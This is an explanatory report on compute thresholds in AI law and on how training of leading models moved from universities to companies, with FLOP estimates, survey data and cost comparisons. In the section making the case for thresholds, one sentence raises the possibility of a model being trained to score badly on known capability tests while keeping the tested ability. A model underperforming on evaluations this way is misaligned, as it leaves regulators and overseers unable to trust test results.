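# The shift of AI research from universities to companies, and whether compute thresholds reach the right developers

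## What is training compute, and why do laws use it to choose whom to regulate?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are programs that learn most of what they do from data. Universities once trained many of the largest models, but companies now train nearly all of them. Over the same period, the amount of arithmetic used to train a leading model, called its training compute, has grown enormously, and legislators have started to use it to decide which developers owe extra duties. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), and laws in California and New York set theirs at 10^26. Under the European act, a developer whose model crosses the threshold must, among other things, assess the large-scale risks the model poses and report serious incidents.

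Training compute is the total number of operations that computers perform to train a model. These rules use it as a proxy for how much harm the model could do, which is harder to determine.

### How to count the operations

A model of the kind these laws cover consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text as tokens (words or fragments of words), compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual one, and slightly adjusts every parameter to reduce the error. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding numbers in floating-point notation, the computer's version of scientific notation, so training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

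FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures a chip's speed, and people often confuse the two. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025), a law article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled and chip performance to the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one NVIDIA A100, a chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a single chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

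There are two ways to work out the total for a given model. One starts from the model itself:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of FLOP that training takes per parameter per token, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. To make a prediction, the computer runs a forward pass, which uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. To learn from the error, it then runs a backward pass, which calculates how the error depends on each layer's parameters and on each layer's inputs. Each of these two calculations takes about as much compute as the forward pass, so together they add 4 FLOP. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters count.

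| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | about 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

The formula's results are close to the figures that developers and researchers report. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11 parameters) × (1.56 × 10^13 tokens), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the same figure for the training budget. NVIDIA's more detailed count for this model is slightly higher, at 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, or about 6.5 FLOP per parameter per token rather than 6. Part of the excess probably comes from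 the steps that relate tokens to one another, which use operations but no parameters. The difference is under 10 percent, so it matters only to developers whose training compute is very close to a threshold.

In the middle row, which uses figures from *UberWeb* (2026), Qwen3-8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters but took more than five times the compute, because Alibaba trained it on far more text. A compute threshold is therefore not a limit on model size.

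The other way to reach the total starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It falls well short of 100 per cent because processors wait for memory and for data from other processors. Epoch AI's current guide to its methods, *Estimation*, puts the typical figure for large runs at 30 to 50 per cent. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 16,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s in a number format common in training. A conference slide by Pavan Balaji, reproduced in the online notes *Llama 3.1*, shows 380 to 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip on 16,384 chips, or about 40 per cent of the peak. At 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip, the cluster performs 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s and would need about 67 days without a break to reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

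An outsider who knew only the number of chips and those 67 days would have to guess the utilisation. A guess of 30 per cent gives 2.8 × 10^25 operations, and a guess of 50 per cent gives 4.7 × 10^25. Both are above the European threshold and below the American ones. For a run close to a threshold, a wrong guess could put the model on the wrong side. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the details of the model whenever it has them.

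### Pre-training and post-training

Both formulas require a decision about which work to include. Developers train a model in two phases. Pre-training is the long first run on an enormous body of text, which gives the model its general knowledge. Post-training then makes the model useful through fine-tuning on smaller, chosen sets of examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Pistillo and colleagues point out that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run. These estimates leave out trial runs, post-training, and inference, the computing a finished model needs to answer its users.

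The preamble to the European act counts compute more broadly, including all activities meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and making artificial training data. Heim and Koessler advised against this, arguing that the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent to the total (14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of). Downstream developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and recounting each time would be a heavy burden for little information.

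They acknowledge a tension in this advice, since post-training adds little to the compute count but can improve a model as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would. They still recommend counting only pre-training, but setting the threshold with the finished model's abilities in mind, perhaps ten times lower for safety, and running any tests on the finished model. That was reasonable on the figures of 2024, but it depends on post-training continuing to use little compute, and they acknowledge that pre-training might one day become less decisive.

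### Why more compute has meant more capability

The technical basis for compute thresholds is scaling laws. When developers increase a model's parameters, training text and compute together, its loss (the amount of error in its predictions) on text it has not seen falls along a smooth, predictable curve. Companies use scaling laws to plan training. Meta chose 405 billion parameters for one model because scaling laws indicated that this was about the best size for the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP it planned to use. Because Meta set the amount of compute first, it could state that figure before training.

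Models with lower loss do better at practical tasks on average, but individual abilities can appear abruptly. Pistillo and colleagues cite arithmetic in the GPT-3 family. The smaller versions scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which corresponds to the version with 13 billion parameters. Some researchers regard such jumps as an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, since a finer measure often shows steady improvement. The reply is that all-or-nothing results are often what matter in practice, such as whether a sum is right or a self-driving car crashes.

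These jumps in capability give regulators a reason to look closely at any model trained on more compute than its predecessors, because nobody can be sure what it will be able to do. They also mean that no particular number of FLOP marks the point where danger begins.

The relation between compute and ability also changes over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. According to estimates collected by Pistillo and colleagues, these gains are equivalent to doubling the available compute about every nine months. A fixed threshold therefore corresponds to a more capable model each year.

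### The case for a threshold

Heim and Koessler argue, mostly on practical grounds, that compute is the best measure of danger currently available when a regulator first has to choose which models to look at. Nobody in this debate claims that it is the best possible measure.

One reason laws use training compute is that a developer can calculate it from its plans before training starts, whereas it can test a model's abilities only once there is a model to test. A law that requires, say, strong protection against theft of the model during training needs a trigger that works that early. Tests of ability have other weaknesses. Small changes in the wording of a question can shift the results, it is very hard to prove that a model cannot do something, and a developer could train a model to score badly on a known test while keeping the ability the test is supposed to detect. A developer that cuts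 compute to stay below a threshold, by contrast, gets a weaker model if it uses the same methods.

Outsiders can also check the figure. Cloud companies already bill by the hour for each chip, so they could confirm roughly how much computing a customer bought without seeing the model's design or data. But the industry has no agreed standard for measuring compute, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that companies may find creative ways to account for it, such as building several models below the threshold and combining their outputs.

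Cost is the reason most relevant to universities. Compute rises with spending, so a high threshold should cover rich developers and spare start-ups and academic researchers. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, assuming that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic. At the speed per chip that Meta achieved, the same runs would cost about $12.5 million and $125 million at the same rent. These sums cover only the chips for the final run. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop. At these rates, Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for that model implies a cost of only $15 million to $26 million. Staff, trial runs and older chips presumably account for much of the gap.

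Training costs rise with compute, but reaching the lower threshold costs a modest amount by industry standards, and that cost is falling. The computing power that a dollar buys from AI chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. If that continues, a training run that cost $70 million in 2024 will cost about $7 million in 2031, and a threshold that nobody adjusts will cover developers whom lawmakers meant to exempt. Advocates of thresholds anticipated this problem. Heim and Koessler want regulators to revise the threshold regularly, and Pistillo and colleagues suggest adding a minimum cost in dollars, as a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have done.

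### A first filter

Compute is linked to harm by three correlations: models trained with more compute tend to have lower loss, models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risk. Each correlation is imperfect, and the last depends heavily on things outside the model, such as who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

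They conclude that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. A developer that crosses a compute threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and perhaps take a few precautions in the meantime. The safeguards required after that should depend on the test results, and a developer whose model turns out to be harmless should be able to drop the precautions. Similarly, the US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and studies the site closely only if it does. They think most rules on AI should not depend on compute at all. A biased hiring tool, for example, does harm regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

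Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, objected in 2024 that compute is a poor guide to risk and that any fixed threshold will soon be out of date. Heim and Koessler accept much of the first point but disagree with her about what the threshold is for. Her objection is nearly decisive if the threshold has to measure danger, but a good deal of error is tolerable if it only has to pick out the handful of models that deserve a look.

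Missing a dangerous model is worse than including a harmless one. If a harmless model falls above the threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork and testing, and the second stage corrects the mistake. A dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the second stage, so the process will miss it unless the law gives the regulator another way to reach it, as the EU AI Act does by letting the European Commission designate models individually. A crude first filter is therefore acceptable only if it misses very few dangerous models.

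Heim and Koessler expect compute thresholds to produce few misses, largely for economic reasons. The most capable general-purpose models need the most compute, only well-resourced organisations can buy that much, and they can also afford to comply. Heim and Koessler knew of exceptions, such as small specialised models for biology, and proposed dealing with those by other means. For everything else, the case for compute thresholds depends on the developers who matter being the ones who can pay for the largest training runs.

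## How did the training of leading AI models move from universities to companies?

Nearly all the organisations that pay for the largest training runs today are companies. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, covers 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them, a university made 1, companies and universities together made 5, and other organisations made 2. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba made 42 of the 95.

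Universities produced more notable AI models than companies until 2014, according to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*. In 2023, companies made 51 notable models and universities made 15. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable models in 2024 and academia produced none.

### What counts as a notable model

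These counts come from Epoch AI's database, and "notable" is Epoch AI's label. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model qualifies if it meets any one of these tests:

- Other papers have cited it more than 5,000 times.
- It cost more than $1 million to train (in 2023 dollars), or at least 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater.
- More than a million people use it each month.
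- It was the best model of its time at a task of real interest, usually on a recognised benchmark (a standard test).
- It has comparable historical importance.

Epoch AI's staff may also add a model that they judge equally notable.

The cost and user tests favour companies, because few universities can spend millions on one model or run a product with a million users. The definition therefore accounts for part of industry's share. A paper usually needs years to collect the 5,000 citations that the citation test requires, and the AI Index used a copy of the database from February 2026, so a university model from 2025 may still be added to the list later.

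Comparisons between years also need care. Epoch AI's *AI Models* page lists the citation requirement as 1,000 rather than 5,000. If Epoch AI raised the requirement, that may partly explain the fall from 15 academic models in 2023 to none in 2024. Epoch AI can also take months to add less prominent models, and it covers language and vision better than specialised fields such as audio.

The list counts a small model that won a benchmark the same as one that cost $100 million. It cannot show who makes the largest models or how many models universities train, which is surely far more than one a year.

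### The record since 2010

In 2012 a university group could still build the best image-recognition model. Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a model called AlexNet in the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. They trained it on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games that perform many multiplications at once. In March 2013 Google bought the three researchers' company, which was less than a year old and had no product and no other staff, as the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo recounted in *From the Lab to Big Tech* (2026).

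In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) studied the models that needed the most computing. They took 650 notable models from the data that grew into Epoch AI's list, and left out those that qualified only through wide use, because companies reach customers more easily. They counted a model as large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time, so the cutoff rises as training runs grow.

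University labs made about 65 per cent of large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the first years of the 2020s. Industry-only teams have led since 2017 and made about 81 per cent in 2022. These shares are based on only about 160 models, a quarter of 650, spread over several decades, so the share for any short period could easily be wrong by several percentage points. But the fall from 65 to 10 per cent is too large to be explained by the small number of models.

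The gap between companies and universities was widest among models that learn from unlabelled data, such as language models. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made 1. The largest model trained on unlabelled data by a university-led team was ProtT5-XXL, which learned from protein sequences. Although the team had access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government facility, it used less than 1 per cent of the compute behind industry's largest model.

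Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. On average, teams with industry authors used hardware about five times as powerful as academic teams did. About 30 per cent of industry teams had better equipment than the best academic groups, though some others had roughly what academics had. Papers often give little detail about computing. In a random sample of 519 papers from the same meeting, the researchers could work out the training compute for only 109 models.

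Their third test covered 25 research topics and about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021. In topics where abstracts used more words related to computing, such as "GPU" and "large-scale", university-only teams wrote a smaller share of the papers. A 10 per cent rise in such words was associated with a 1.73 per cent fall in that share, or 2.76 per cent in language modelling. This evidence is weaker because the word list includes everyday terms such as "size" and "months", and because companies may have moved into language and translation for profit, regardless of how much computing those fields need.

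Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reached a similar result with a different method in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (*Science*, 2023). They found that industry's share of the ten largest models of each period, measured by parameters, rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. On the 20 benchmarks they followed, companies, alone or with universities, held the top score 62 per cent of the time before 2017, and since 2020 they had held it 91 per cent of the time.

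### Which universities lost ground

Some universities fared better than others. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Conferences shape this field more than journals do, so the papers they accept are a fair measure of who takes part in research.

Ahmed and Wahed treated AlexNet's win as a shock that almost nobody had foreseen. It transformed ten AI conferences and had little effect on the other 47, which covered subjects such as mobile computing. They used those 47 to build a statistical stand-in that matched the AI conferences' record before 2012. The stand-in's later path estimated what would have happened without the rise of deep learning, the method behind AlexNet. The table gives the gap between the real and the estimated number of papers, per AI conference per year. The last column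 comes from a check in which they divided the credit for each paper among its authors.

| Group | Papers with at least one author from the group | Credit divided among authors |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (not significant) | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (not significant) | −6.2 |
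| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

The top universities gained almost as much as the technology companies, partly by working with them. Joint papers between companies and the top 50 universities rose by about 26 per conference per year, compared with about 4 for universities ranked 301 to 500. On the stricter count, every group of universities outside the top 50 fell short of its expected share of papers. That share is an estimate, and because AI conferences grew quickly in those years, a lower-ranked university may have fallen short of it while publishing more than before.

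The design gives good evidence that deep learning caused the change. The effect on technology companies disappeared when Ahmed and Wahed ran the same analysis on software engineering conferences, or with a false date of 2009 for the shock. Their further claim, that access to computing power drove the split, is harder to establish because deep learning raised the demand for computing, data and scarce specialists at the same time, and the method cannot separate their effects.

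### Where the researchers went

Researchers also moved to companies. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that the share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who took jobs in industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to almost 70 per cent in 2020. Companies' hiring of AI professors had risen eightfold since 2006.

A 2026 working paper by Ufuk Akcigit of the University of Chicago, Emin Dinlersoz of the US Census Bureau and colleagues follows about 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades. The share working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019, as the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported in *Seven in Ten "AI Talents" Choose Companies over Academia* (2026). Almost half already worked in industry before the shift began, so the share of researchers at companies grew much less than the share of large models trained there.

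*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) finds that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry. In *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, Schneier cites the study's estimate that researchers about five years into their careers whose work ranked among the most cited were 100 times as likely to move to industry the following year as those with ten years' experience and average citations.

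Sam Work interviewed 12 researchers in universities and companies for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016). Most thought that hiring ran in cycles and that researchers would return to universities when companies lost interest. Ten years later, companies have not lost interest. According to ifanr's *AI Has Sped Up Science and Is Hollowing Out the Universities* (2026), Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70 per cent of researchers who moved to companies were still there five years after moving.

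The share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who went into industry peaked at 77 per cent in 2022 and fell to 65 per cent in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The number entering industry hardly changed (280 in 2022 and 288 in 2024), while the number staying in academia rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI says this challenges the idea of a brain drain. Universities still made only one notable model on their own in 2025. It is early to judge, because new PhDs need some years to build a research group, but a shortage of people does not seem to be the main reason universities don't train leading models.

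### Why the models moved

Besiroglu and colleagues offer four reasons for the divide: universities have less money, fewer engineers, poorer access to large computing clusters, and different research aims. Salaries may also contribute, since they influence where the best researchers work.

Cost is the best-supported explanation. The compute used to train notable models has doubled roughly every five or six months since the early 2010s, and no university's budget grows at that rate. Ahmed and Wahed compare two figures from before the present boom. Training AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, cost an estimated $35 million, while Carnegie Mellon University's robotics lab, the largest in the world, had a yearly budget of $90 million. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson report that US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, while companies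 worldwide spent more than $340 billion. The two totals differ in scope, but the second is more than 200 times the first. Thompson told MIT Sloan that the group's research showed academics getting "priced out".

A survey of AI researchers in the United States seems to contradict the cost explanation, but it covers typical AI projects, which are nowhere near the frontier, so it does not rule out that explanation for leading models. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 500 researchers in 2022, about two-thirds of them academics. If their project's budget doubled, 52 per cent said they would hire people first, and only about a fifth said they would buy computing first. Academics and industry researchers reported similar GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive projects, though an older chip does much less computing in an hour. The people most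 worried about computing were those who already used a great deal of it.

There is less evidence that engineering expertise contributed to the shift. A run on thousands of chips needs people who can split a model across machines and deal with hardware failures, while a PhD student often works alone or in a small team. Besiroglu and colleagues compared prominent papers on language processing and found that those from industry often dealt with such engineering problems, while those from universities hardly ever did. This indicates that the expertise is in companies, but a university with enough money could presumably hire engineers, so universities may lack them largely because of the cost.

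Many of the companies with leading AI groups, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, also own data centres, which their researchers can often use cheaply or free. Ahmed and Wahed found that large companies outside the technology sector, though also rich, made no measurable gains at AI conferences after 2012. Money alone was evidently not enough, but technology companies also had data and products that could use the results, so the finding does not show how much owning data centres mattered.

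Pay explains a good deal of why researchers moved to companies. Measured in 2015 dollars, the top 1 per cent of AI researchers in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, according to Akcigit and colleagues. Pay for the top 1 per cent in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000, so the gap grew about fivefold. Researchers who left for industry earned on average 63 per cent more than similar academics who changed universities, the Segye Ilbo reports. Pay and computing are hard to separate as motives, because the same employers offer both. The Berkeley professor Anca Dragan said on joining DeepMind that she needed its data, computing and budget for safety research, according to ifanr. Work's interviewees mostly cited freedom, which for some meant not having to apply for grants.

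Companies and universities also have different incentives, since a small improvement in a well-explored field can be worth a lot to a company but very little to a professor looking for a new idea. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), a review of this literature, cites several studies in which industrial research concentrates on fewer tasks and methods. Academics still study large models. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counts 4,851 papers on foundation models (large models that others adapt to many uses) from academic institutions and 1,425 from industrial ones. But universities now mostly study models that companies have trained. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

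### Partial exceptions

Organisations outside industry that still train large models usually have exceptional support. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Chinese research organisations made a notable fraction of the large models from outside industry. They credit government-sponsored labs such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which give researchers money and computing on what they call an unrivalled scale. The gap between companies and other research organisations may therefore be narrower in China.

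Tsinghua University in Beijing has made 26 notable models since 2014, as many as Stanford, and took part in four in 2025. Only one notable model that year was purely academic, so at least three of Tsinghua's four, and at least two of the University of Illinois's three, were made with partners outside academia.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle founded by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, is neither a university nor a company. It made 12 notable models between 2014 and 2025, but only one of them in 2025. Its OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, on several benchmarks despite having nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI attributes this performance to careful selection and cleaning of the training data.

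## Who has the computing power, and how far can a university get?

Companies train nearly all the leading models and own most of the machines that can train them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists about 500 such machines that began operating between 2019 and early 2025.

### Who owns the largest machines

No official register of AI supercomputers exists. The Top500, the traditional ranking of supercomputers, relies on owners to volunteer information, and its test uses high-precision arithmetic that AI training mostly doesn't need. Pilz and colleagues therefore searched Google automatically for phrases such as "GPU cluster", one 12-day window at a time, and used a language model to extract names and chip counts from the results. They checked each system by hand, and added others from the Top500 and from Epoch AI's records of notable models. They included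 only machines that used chips suited to AI, were on a single campus, and had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading machine at the time, measured as the advertised peak speed of all the chips added together.

Companies' share of the total performance rose from under 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025. The share of governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent, and machines with mixed ownership made up the rest. The leading public machines became 1.9 times as powerful each year, while the leading company machines became 2.7 times as powerful. In 2019 the most powerful machine was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion and more than 50 times Summit's performance. The largest public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National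 Laboratory, cost about $600 million and had 22 per cent of Colossus's performance.

The list covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Pilz and colleagues found about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. A single new entry could noticeably change the shares, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The private sector's lead is much more certain. Governments publicise their machines more than companies do, so the list probably understates the private share. The 15 per cent figure includes national laboratories, so universities hold less than that.

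Epoch AI has since retired this dataset. Instead of searching for buildings, it now starts from the chips that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and other suppliers have delivered, and divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. This figure does not continue the 80 per cent series, because it covers five companies and not a whole sector. The other 29 per cent belongs to smaller cloud companies, AI developers that own chips, Chinese buyers and any public owners, among others.

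The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use separately, in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. OpenAI used about 1.7 million at the end of 2025 (uncertainty range about 1.25 to 2.2 million), and the five largest Western developers together used about 6 million. About half of OpenAI's computing power went to serving its users rather than to research and training.

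A university that owns no supercomputer could in principle also rent chips to train a large model. But Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can cost more than academic researchers can pay.

### What academics have

In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions what computing power they could use for one project. Typically, they could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped researchers could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10 per cent had access to H100s, then the newest chips in general use, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing.

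The lack of cloud budgets is partly a sensible choice. A machine with eight A100s, the generation before the H100, cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving the same machine from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. But purchased machines have a fixed capacity. Two-thirds of respondents rated their cluster at three out of five or lower, and some waited two or three days for chips to become available. For 41 per cent, the institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines, which limited each job to the chips in a single machine.

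Fifty volunteers recruited through social media and academic chat groups are a small sample, and the researchers most frustrated by their equipment may have been the most likely to answer. But an earlier, larger survey had similar results. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) found that 62 per cent of 229 respondents working on language processing, some of them in companies, had fewer than eight GPUs. Fifteen people had access to more than 100 each, and together they accounted for about 86 per cent of all the GPUs in the survey.

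Computing power also varies widely within academia. A professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college had no cluster, only four gaming-class GPUs in a desktop computer. A Swiss respondent expected 10,000 H100s for the country's universities to share.

Accepted papers on foundation models from 2022 to 2024 used a median of four GPUs, according to *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. But only about one paper in six gave the number, and the numbers given tend to be too low. When the researchers asked first authors, 46 per cent said they had used more GPUs than the paper stated and 15 per cent said fewer. Some had left out failed experiments, and others had reported only their main set-up.

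Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted GPU models and counts from 13,921 papers at three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2025 papers that gave a count, 11.7 per cent used nine or more GPUs. The combined peak speed of the median paper's hardware rose from 91 trillion FLOP/s in 2020 to 1,248 trillion FLOP/s in 2025. The 2025 figure equals the speed of four A100s, so the typical set-up was still about the one that Khandelwal and colleagues had found a year earlier. The increase came mainly from newer chips and set-ups of three to eight GPUs, and hardly at all from large clusters.

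### Do more chips make a paper more influential?

A university with few chips can still do influential work. Chen and colleagues ranked papers from 2020 to 2023 by the computing power of their hardware. The top fifth accounted for 84 to 90 per cent of the reported power each year, but received 27 to 32 per cent of the citations and 20 to 33 per cent of the awards. Papers in the top fifth were still more likely to be among the most cited tenth for their conference and year, at 14.5 per cent compared with 9.1 per cent of the others.

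After adjusting for topic, conference, year and team size, they found that a tenfold increase in hardware was associated with a rise of 3.5 places out of 100 in a paper's citation ranking. Adding hardware to the statistical model explained less than half a percentage point more of the differences between papers. *The Role of Computing Resources* found a somewhat stronger link with citations when it measured total speed in FLOP/s instead of the number of GPUs, so the quality of the chips may matter more than the count. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that the number of GPUs was the more consistent predictor. The two studies cover different papers and years, and neither can show that hardware causes citations.

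Both studies look mainly at papers that conferences accepted, so they miss experiments that nobody could afford to run, and more data of the same kind would not fill that gap. Chen and colleagues also cannot count computing done elsewhere. A researcher who sends questions to a company's model over the internet may report no GPUs, yet depend on one of the largest training runs in the world. The results support the claim that a small lab can write a much-cited paper, but they don't show that it can study everything worth studying, and they have no bearing on whether it could train a leading model.

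### From four chips to a threshold

The time a cluster needs to train a model is the model's training compute divided by the speed the cluster reaches in practice. At the 40 per cent utilisation that Pilz and colleagues assume, 1,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each, almost exactly the peak of an H100, perform 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. They need 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days, to reach 10^25 FLOP.

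The table below adds a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines use it as a sign that a model is general-purpose and so subject to the AI Act's basic duties, which are lighter than those at 10^25 FLOP.

| Hardware, at 40 per cent utilisation | 10^23 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 A100s | 6 years | 630 years | 6,300 years |
| 4 chips at 10^15 FLOP/s | 2 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |
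| 1,000 chips at 10^15 FLOP/s | 3 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| Colossus in March 2025 (200,000 chips) | 21 minutes | 35 hours | 15 days |

Even the lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP, was out of reach with the equipment of a typical academic in 2024. To measure what such equipment can do, Khandelwal and colleagues timed short stretches of training on different sets of GPUs and extrapolated to the full run. Four A100s could train Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, in 18 days. Running at peak speed the whole time, those chips would perform 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, about a fiftieth of the threshold. Their largest test, a model with 6.9 billion parameters on eight H100s, would take 32 days and use at most 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

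Even these training times took some skill to achieve. With standard settings, the four A100s would have needed 41 days to train Pythia-1B. Across the Pythia models, training with standard settings took six times as long as the chips' advertised speeds implied, and tuning the settings made it 4.3 times faster on average. A team without that expertise would probably not reach 40 per cent.

Few academic projects could keep a set of chips for longer than six months. Over that period, 10^23 FLOP takes 16 chips, 10^25 takes about 1,600 and 10^26 about 16,000. Sixteen chips is at the top of what Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents reported, though they had them only for days. Someone with a grant could also rent chips. At $1.80 an hour for an H100, the price Heim and Koessler used, 10^23 FLOP would cost about $125,000, which a well-funded lab could pay. That is roughly a hundredth of the cost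 of 10^25. A few universities can therefore reach the lowest threshold alone if one project matters enough to them, but at 10^25 and above they need to use someone else's computers.

### Public machines in the United States

The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) started as a pilot in January 2024. It lends researchers time on existing public supercomputers and provides credits and services that companies donate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the first allocations in 2024 totalled about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP across all projects, even if every chip ran at full speed. That is about a third of the compute needed to train one model at the European threshold. Most of the pilot's capacity at the time came from the Summit supercomputer, which was due to shut down that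 October.

The hardware has improved since. The slides *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) list five federally supported systems with a total of 1,360 H100-class chips. The largest, Vista at the Texas Advanced Computing Center, has 608. By January 2026, NVIDIA, Amazon and Google had paused their cloud offers, while Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park were still taking part.

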